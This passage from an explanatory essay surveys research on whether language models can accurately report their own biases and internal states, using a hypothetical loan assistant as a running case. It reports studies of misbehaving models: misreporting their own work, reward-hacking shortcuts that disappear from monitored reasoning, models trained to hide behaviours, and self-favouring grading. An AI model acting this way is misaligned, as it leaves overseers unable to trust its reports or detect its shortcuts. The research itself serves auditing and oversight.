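Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

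The difference may come from the tasks. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review changes almost any reader's verdict, so a larger model could improve by understanding reviews better, without knowing more about itself. A general understanding of lending isn't enough to tell how this particular assistant would decide a borderline loan application.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model identify its key reasons before making the edit. The edits then overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important, but were less successful overall at changing the model's decision. A developer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the less accurate method.

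### Habits that nobody trained in

The evidence that models can describe themselves accurately is weakest for their ordinary habits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, to each model 30 times. The answers were consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' responses to everyday requests on the same traits. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged .09 across the five traits, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18.

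The human ratings agreed fairly well with those of three judge models (.51), so the low figure doesn't mean that the models all behaved alike. Self-descriptions came closest to the human ratings on verbosity, with a correlation of .40, though the margin of error was wide. On caution the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

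If a module used another model to check these self-descriptions, the results could be misleading. For responsiveness, a trait that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judge models' ratings but at .18 with people's. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that the models' self-descriptions and ratings may reflect a shared idea of a good assistant that people don't see in the responses.

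In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's self-report contains anything beyond such a shared picture. They measured the behaviour of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine tests, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. One test recorded, for each school subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". A model with self-knowledge should predict more accurately when the question is about itself.

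The table shows the correlation between different sources' predictions and a model's behaviour. The last column is for DiscrimEval, a test of how decisions vary with a person's demographic group.

| Source of the prediction | Average of nine tests | Demographic decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 | −.11 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | .16 | .15 |
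| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | .24 | .26 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | .28 | .26 |
| Other models asked about themselves, shown the exact questions | .35 | .29 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 | .31 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted its behavior at least as well as its own did. Naming the model mainly made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a small difference in their favor.

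For a loan assistant, the demographic column is the closest available evidence. From a description alone, the models' reports about their own bias were slightly worse than useless. There was something for them to know about themselves, since much of the variation on this test was specific to each model. Once the models saw the exact questions, their predictions contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not account for. This could be some self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar note that it could also come from reading the questions well.

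### Why the results differ

The successful reports mostly concern preferences that researchers had just trained in, using examples with no competing explanation. For example, Macbeth's five weights determined all his choices. By contrast, an assistant's native bias comes from its training as a whole, where it is one faint pattern among many. An assistant trained on a lender's past decisions would fall between these two cases. It would learn real preferences, perhaps including a prejudice from the old files, but debt and income would explain most of those decisions.

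Small biases are also hard to report, even for a model that reports large ones well. Weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58. If reports correlate with the true weights at .74, the best estimate from a report has a typical error of 58 × √(1 − .74²), or about 39. Such a report can show that an assistant puts a large weight on debt, but it can't distinguish a weight of 5 on religion from a weight of zero. A bias of a few percentage points is likely to come from a weight that small.

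Predicting a single answer also differs from knowing a habit. Binder and colleagues asked about the response to a specific prompt, which the model can compute on the spot. How much more often an assistant denies one religious group than another is a pattern across thousands of runs. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run contains this information, so a model cannot recall it unless it has learned it separately. A harness could supply the record, but the model would then have no advantage over an outsider reading the same history. In their experiment, a separate analyst model given that history made better predictions than the model itself (.28 against .19).

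Explanations are more accurate when the true reason is also a plausible one, as Nisbett and Wilson found with people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave judge models another model's answer to a yes-or-no question that required factual reasoning, then asked them to predict its answer to a modified question. Including the model's explanation improved accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, and it helped human participants too. Explanations of this kind convey which facts the model relied on. A loan explanation that cites a high debt-to-income ratio may well help predict the decision for the next applicant with high debt. It doesn't help predict how religion affects the decision, because religion is not a plausible reason for the assistant to cite.

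### What the answer about religion is worth

Suppose the module reopens one denied application and asks the assistant, "Did religion matter?" If the assistant says no, it is probably right, even if it is biased. In the test of Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier, the size of the shift and its p-value imply that the decision flipped in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs. In the other 86%, changing the religious affiliation did not change the decision. An assistant that always answered no would therefore be right about most applications, and the module could collect thousands of accurate answers from a biased assistant.

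The module could ask about the tendency instead: "Do you treat applicants of different religions differently?" How much the answer should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often a biased assistant says yes than an unbiased one. Suppose again that 3 of 20 features cause a bias, so that the chance for any one of them is 15% before asking. Suppose also that the assistant admits a real bias 12% of the time, about as often as the responses in the flipped pairs cited religion, and wrongly reports a bias 5% of the time. The chance that a bias exists after a no is

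(0.15 × 0.88) / (0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

which is almost the same as before. After a yes it is about 30%. These rates are invented, and a lender would have to measure them for its own assistant, but the imbalance holds whenever a model rarely admits to a bias.

The module can still use self-reports to decide what to test. It can ask which features might sway an AI loan officer without saying that the question is about the assistant, which removes much of the flattery without reducing accuracy. It can also look at biases that auditors have measured in similar models. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, those measurements predicted behaviour better than any self-report. The module should run a paired test for religion whatever the assistant answers, but an answer that religion might matter is a reason to run that test first.

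## Access to internal states, with and without training

A model's report about itself can match its behaviour through luck or common sense, so comparing the two does not show where the report came from. Researchers can also change a language model's internal state while it runs and see whether its report changes too, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their shoppers.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

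As a model reads, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word, and each of its layers (usually several dozen) updates them. The model's weights stay the same from one loan application to the next, but its activations depend on the text and hold what the model has computed about it so far. A pattern of activations can stand for a concept. Adding the pattern for "dust" makes the model more likely to write about dust, even if the prompt is unrelated.

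In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used such patterns to create internal states whose content he knew. The experiment has four steps:

1. Find the pattern. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. The remainder is the concept's vector, v.
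2. Explain the setup. A prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials.
3. Inject. On some trials, from just before the question until the end of the reply, he replaced the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. On control trials he changed nothing.
4. Ask. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

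The prompt is identical in both kinds of trial, so it gives no clue about whether a concept was injected. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model reported a detection before naming the concept. The order matters because a model steered towards dust soon starts writing about dust, and could then infer the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so it was not simply becoming more agreeable. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models tested, also did best, which is some reason to expect newer models to do better.

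On most trials, though, the model failed. Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial, as when an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also did much better when it was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised anything about the concept. A reflection module in routine use would get the vaguer question, since nobody can tell it in advance which influence to look for.

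In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model had to judge one of its earlier replies, which is closer to a module's work. He wrote an irrelevant word, "bread", into the conversation as the model's answer. When asked about it afterwards, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before that answer, the model wrongly accepted his word as one it had intended. Its judgement evidently drew on those earlier activations as well as on the text.

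If a module continues the original conversation, the same weights process the same text and reproduce the same activations. If it pastes last month's decisions into a new prompt, or if the developer has since retrained the model, those activations are lost and the module has only the text to work from.

### Detecting an anomaly without knowing what it is

An assistant that can report that something influenced it is not much use to a lender unless it can also say what. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models noticed injections much more often than they could name the concept, and their wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which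 made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

If a model noticed an injection by reading its content, it should at least guess a related concept, such as "law" for "justice". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and arrive at the concept by other means, mainly because the injection makes the right word more likely to come up. They tested this by writing the concept into the model's earlier reply as a hint. At one layer, the hint raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. It raised detection by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who have a real signal that something happened but make up the explanation afterwards.

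Even the detections should be discounted somewhat, because at many layers the models were just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it said yes to an absurd question about somebody injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It said yes more often than in either of these cases when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so part of the effect remains.

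Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, offer the best evidence that this remaining part has a definite mechanism. In Gemma 3 27B, they found one set of components that responds to disturbances in the activations and, when active, suppresses a second set that by default pushes the model towards answering no. The base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant, lacks this circuit and reported an injection on roughly 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell trials with an injection from those without appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after training only to imitate good replies.

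Macar and colleagues also suspected that assistants learn to deny having internal states as part of learning to refuse requests. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose about sixfold.

| Model | Notices an injection | Notices it and names the concept | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not counted separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
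| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusal | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Qwen and Llama figures leave out incoherent replies, and each comes from the layer that gave the best result, which for Qwen differs between columns. The last row also overstates how well detection would work in practice, because half of all trials in a laboratory can be injections, while disturbances at a loan desk would presumably be rare. If 100 of 10,000 decisions involved a disturbance, the modified Gemma would catch about 64 and raise about 720 false alarms on the other 9,900 decisions.

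An anomaly detector might also respond to things that are not internal, such as an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this with a third type of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. When the only options were "injected thought" and "no intervention", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected real injections about as well as Lindsey's models had, but they also classified many of the odd prompts as injections. When a third option covered interference through the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama was near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Gemma mostly reported no intervention.

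Singh and colleagues consider the circuit in Gemma compatible with their view, because finding it does not show whether the signal tracks the model's own processing or anything unusual. They could not run their test on the Claude models because outsiders cannot access the activations, so Opus 4.1 might still pass. The distinction matters in practice because a loan assistant that detects only general oddity would flag strangely written applications but not ordinary-looking ones that it decides with a bias.

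Singh and colleagues also found a similar confusion in a different kind of experiment, where models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. In one version, a simple classifier given only the input did about as well as the model, so success did not require privileged access. In another, the researchers shuffled the labels before computing the pattern in the activations, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped. The models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label.

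They also argue that even privileged access would not amount to introspection. A model that classifies a film review as positive necessarily gets its answer from its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. In their view, the word should apply only when a model runs a second process that monitors the first. A lender might not need to meet this stricter standard, provided that the model's reports were accurate.

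### Information that never reaches the answer

Asking a model *where* a disturbance was avoids the problem of models that lean towards yes. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 3 32B. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, added a vector four times as large as its typical activations to the activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear probe on the activations at the point where the model was about to answer. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these activations for each of the nine options and picks the option with the highest sum.

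OLMo's developers have published its weights from many stages of training, so the researchers could track both scores over time. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as picking one of the nine sentences at random. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

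Early in training, a very simple program could read the answer from the model's activations, but the answer had no effect on what the model wrote. The later score of 89.6% is far above Lindsey's 20%, but Rubin and colleagues caution against reading much into it. Even in a network with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A strong disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so reporting it may not require any general ability to inspect one's own processing. The model's score was also fragile, dropping to 37.7% when the researchers made the same change at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

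A lender with access to the model's activations might prefer to train a probe to recognise decisions that religion has influenced, instead of relying on the model's report. The probe would need labelled examples. Rubin and colleagues used 288 for each probe, and knew the labels because they had made the changes themselves. For loan decisions, the labels would have to come from paired tests, so a probe could extend those tests to new applications but could not replace them.

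Models do better at predicting their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of tests in which models answer questions about their own outputs without writing out any reasoning. In one test, the model names a particular word of the reply it would give. In another, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning at length. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions of the choices it would make after reasoning also matched those choices more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did.

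The second result could be useful at a loan desk, where an assistant might be able to warn that its quick verdict on a file would change if it thought for longer. The comparison is weaker as evidence of privileged access because the outsiders were different models. The objection from Song and colleagues applies here, since a near-twin might have predicted just as well. Naphade and colleagues left out tests of access to activations because they had found that ability very limited even in large models. Their results therefore do not address the criticisms of the injection experiments.

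### From an implant to an ordinary bias

The injection experiments show that some of a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state, because the reports change when a researcher changes only that state. Comparing reports with behaviour could not show this. At least some of these reports are therefore more than plausible stories assembled from the model's training text.

Detecting an injected vector is still far from noticing a bias. An injected vector comes from outside the network and clashes with the rest of the context, and the circuit in Gemma responds to that kind of clash. A bias that a model acquired in training is part of how it normally processes an application. If the assistant gives slightly more credit to applicants of one religion, it does so on every file, so an anomaly detector has no undisturbed state to compare with.

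An ordinary bias is probably far weaker on any one file than the signals researchers inject, which would make it even harder to notice. Researchers make injections strong enough to notice, and in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues the injection exceeded everything else in the activations.

A model could know exactly which concepts are active and still not know whether they biased its decision. When a loan application mentions a mosque, the assistant's activations will almost certainly represent religion, because that is part of reading the text. The report "I am representing this applicant's religion" would therefore be correct whether or not religion affected the decision. The lender needs to know what effect the representation had, and none of the injection experiments tested reports of that kind.

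Atkinson and colleagues come closer, since their models had to report how much each attribute influenced their choices. They compared versions of Qwen3-32B that made similarly good choices but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each model, they estimated which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce reports to use it. Consistent with this, the reports of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, became markedly more accurate when they restricted its training to the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

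Across 32 matched pairs, the overlap between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In principle, an auditor could use this measure to decide whether to trust a report without knowing whether it is true. But these preferences were large, and the researchers had added them in a small set of separate weights, which made the overlap easy to measure. An ordinary bias is spread through the network, and nobody knows whether the mechanism that produces reports has access to it.

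### Training models to describe their own behaviour

If the network contains the information, training might teach the model to report it, as it did when Plunkett and colleagues trained models on accurate reports of their own preferences. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much larger scale in *Introspection Adapters*. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that developers can attach to a model and remove. An introspection adapter makes a model describe its own behaviour when asked.

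The researchers first made 682 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, in eight categories. One variant always chose the cheapest home, one introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and one played down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter on many of these variants together, so that attaching it to any one of them produced a correct first-person description of that variant's behaviour. In a second round of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones. The adapter they used most was trained on variants from six of the eight categories.

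The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring one country's interests, and were trained not to admit to them. An investigating agent questions each model with the help of a tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. Ten guesses is generous, but every tool had the same allowance. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best of the tools that examine a model's activations or weights.

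A harder case was a model with 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, scoring well with a program that grades responses. The model reported 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had picked up without direct training. It never reported the aim. A reflection module with such an adapter might list several of a loan assistant's habits but miss their common cause, and correcting the habits would leave that cause in place.

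Shenoy and colleagues also ran an experiment that almost exactly matches the situation of a reflection module. In the usual setup, the adapter learns from variants of a clean model, and the behaviour it has to discover is added later. This would be like a lender checking what a new round of training has done to the assistant. But a bias from the assistant's original training is already in the base model, and therefore in every variant the adapter learns from.

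The researchers recreated this situation with two behaviours from AuditBench. One was unconditional praise for a particular group of users, and the other was passing off hard-coded answers as real solutions to programming problems. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the responses reported it. When the behaviour had been in the base model all along, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Direct questioning without the adapter gave 0% in both cases. (This comparison used adapters without the second round of training, which generally improves the results.)

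Even at a rate of 8%, a module could get a correct report by asking many times. If the responses were independent, 50 of them would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) of including at least one correct report. But false reports accumulate in the same way. Shenoy and colleagues found that adapters often attribute behaviours from their training set to models that do not have them, especially to the base model. In another test, the adapter reported hidden abilities in 33.0% of responses when the model was hiding them, and in 15.8% when it was not. The module would therefore end up with a long list of reported behaviours, many of which the assistant does not have, and would need a paired test for each.

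Some of these problems may shrink with better models and training. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Even a very small adapter, a fixed vector added at a single layer, more than doubled the rate of correct reports in the 14-billion model. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the information and needed only a little help to report it, which agrees with the effect of removing refusal from Gemma. They do not claim that the adapter gives a model privileged access in the sense used by Binder and colleagues.

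None of this shows that an adapter could report a small bias. The spelling errors and the choice of the cheapest home appear in the model's responses, so training on those responses can store a definite pattern, but a shift of 3.7 percentage points in approvals isn't visible in any single response. A developer could include biases of this size among the training variants, but would first have to confirm with paired tests that each variant had the bias its label described.

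### Confessions

Another approach is to train a model to report on the answer it has just given. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is prompted for a confession, in which it lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubtful judgment calls. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the score for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it broke a rule.

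In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "12" or "18" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, then reported in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

OpenAI reports an average miss rate of 4.4% in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A miss is a run in which the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it. The rate is a share of all runs, so it doesn't measure how often the model failed to confess when it broke an instruction. With 44 misses in 1,000 runs, the model would have concealed or overlooked about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in 500 runs, but 44% if it broke them in only 100.

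The most encouraging result came from an experiment in which the researchers deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this judge, so its answers got worse according to a stronger evaluator. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and it eventually confessed in nearly all the runs where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

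Confessions would help a lender catch violations that are visible in a single file, such as a skipped required check or an invented income figure. They would be less useful for detecting bias, because almost all the misses that OpenAI examined came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model had not recognised. If religion still influenced an assistant that had been told to ignore it, the assistant would find only debt and income in its reasoning and report in good faith that it had complied. The judge would have the same file and would probably reward that answer. Rewarding honesty makes a model more willing to report what it can find, but it does not add evidence to the file.

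### When admissions are punished

OpenAI deliberately kept the two scores separate, and a training run at Google suggests why that matters. Google used this small run, which did not contribute to any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task.

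The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

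Anyone monitoring this model through its reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the 26% rise in telltale features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 that were not mentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, including 46 that were not mentioned.

A lender could easily put the same pressure on its own assistant. Suppose its reflection module searches the assistant's reasoning for references to religion, marks those decisions as biased, and uses them as bad examples in the next round of training. The assistant could improve its score by giving religion less weight or by no longer mentioning it, and the training would reward either change equally. If the assistant stopped mentioning religion but still used it in decisions, the module would report a steady decline in bias when the bias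 had only become unverbalized. It would be safer to penalize differences in decisions measured by paired tests and to keep the reasoning out of the score.

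## Letting the model grade and revise its own work

A lender that can't rely on the assistant's account of its decisions could still have the assistant check those decisions. The reflection module would reopen last month's files, ask the model to grade each decision, and have it redo the ones with poor grades. This requires no human reviewer or outside data, so it is practical to run on every file. It works only if the model grades its decisions fairly and its second attempts are better than its first.

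### Telling self-preference from quality

A model shows self-preference when, as a judge, it rates its own outputs above equally good or better ones. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that models recognise their own text and favour it. They compared the scores that a judge gave its own text with those it gave to other models' text. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that a model that really does write better would also give its own text higher scores, even without any bias.

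Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore added human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models rated the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers then fitted

judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ (only if the answer is the judge's own)

where δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and γ is its self-preference. Suppose that β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and δ is zero, and that people rate two answers at 0.5 each. The judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

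GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ, two older Claude models had a γ near zero, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The judges that favoured themselves also favoured other models from the same developer, so a lender can't solve the problem by having a related model do the grading. The sizes of these biases are less certain than the pattern, because the annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When human ratings capture quality poorly, some of the real difference in quality is counted in γ, which could make the strongest models look more biased than they are.

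In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the combined verdicts of a panel of three strong models in place of human ratings. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen did not favor itself. The smallest models had the most self-preference. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion weights.

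But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones would get a similar score. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 5% of comparisons with a much larger model's. If the tiny model judges by tossing a coin, it gives itself 50% of the wins, 45 percentage points too many, even though it has no preference for itself. Such uncertainty may explain most of the published effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to it.

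In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to remove both problems. They kept only judges that could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. They then had each judge compare its own answer with an almost equally good one from another model, meaning that the answers' scores from two other models differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Finally, they subtracted a baseline for the judge's general tastes, measured on pairs that did not include its own answers.

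Across 20 models, the more capable ones often had more self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference fell with model size, but that trend comes largely from very small models, which may have been guessing, so it is poor evidence that a frontier model will grade itself fairly.

Self-preference comes partly from style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. A lender could use both methods without retraining the model.

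Even the best recent models produce work that a fair judge would return for revision. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them met the standard the group expects of its employees. If a model graded such work highly, it might be favouring its own output, or it might not detect what was missing. In either case, a reflection module would accept work that needed revision.

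*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A loan assistant could make the same kind of mistake. If its harness cut off long applications, the module might conclude that applicants with long files tend to leave out their income.

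### What changes when the model knows the work is its own

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose from the same sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 that would make the best story. Each model did this 30 times, and the same ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

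When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was almost zero (0.003 points), excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Including them raised it to 0.18, but an analysis that let self-preference vary among the ten judges found no significant effect overall.

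Then the researchers added labels. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, and described each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. The average scores were:

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

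All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The label raised scores by about 0.4 points, and the true author made no difference.

A loan decision resembles these selections more than an essay, because the assistant chooses between fixed options. Most of the favouritism at a loan desk would therefore probably come from telling the model that the decisions are its own, as in "review your decisions from last month". The module can avoid this by leaving out who made the decisions. But if it includes the assistant's written reasons, the model may recognise its own work from the style, even without a label.

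Attribution also affects whether a model corrects mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, which the model has to continue. A model that corrects the user's 3 evidently knows enough to correct its own. Tsui defined the blind spot as

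1 − (share of its own errors corrected) / (share of the user's errors corrected)

so a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The test covered trivial slips like this one as well as wrong steps in longer mathematical solutions. The average blind spot of 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

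Tsui traced this to training data. Ordinary collections of example conversations consist almost entirely of polished answers, and the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of these examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. For models with no extra training, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%. Reasoning models had a small or slightly negative blind spot, so we can infer little from the headline figure about the best models of 2026, which mostly reason before they answer.

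Tsui had planted the errors discussed so far. When the models saw mistakes they had really made, attributed to the user, they caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The mistakes they caught are ones they could have corrected but didn't. They may not know how to correct the rest, in which case changing the attribution won't help.

If a module pastes the model's old decisions into a new prompt as somebody else's work, the model is more likely to correct them, but it loses access to its activations from the original conversation. Lindsey found that such activations could inform a model's judgement of its own replies. That access is weak and unreliable, though, so a lender would probably do better with the new prompt.

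### When revision helps

Every item in Tsui's benchmark starts with an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. At a loan desk, most initial decisions are presumably right, so the harm from bad corrections could easily exceed the benefit from good ones.

Let a be the share of decisions that are right at first, f the share of wrong decisions that revision fixes, and b the share of right decisions that it breaks. The right decisions after one round are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

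a₁ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the gain:

gain = (1 − a)f − ab

Revision can lower accuracy even if it fixes wrong decisions at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. Suppose the assistant gets 90% of decisions right, and revision fixes 20% of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, it fixes 20 of the 100 wrong ones and breaks 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%.

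Setting the gain to zero gives the accuracy at which fixes and breakages balance:

a* = f / (f + b)

Revision raises a model's accuracy if it is below a* and lowers it if it is above. In the example, a* is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. If the rates stay constant, each round multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − f − b, here 0.75. Accuracy therefore goes from 0.9 to 0.875, 0.856 and 0.842, and continues towards 0.8. In practice the rates would change because the model fixes the easy mistakes first, but this mostly makes later rounds less useful.

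The formula also shows why revision becomes harder to justify as models improve. At 90% accuracy, revision helps only if f is more than nine times b, and at 99%, only if f is more than 99 times b.

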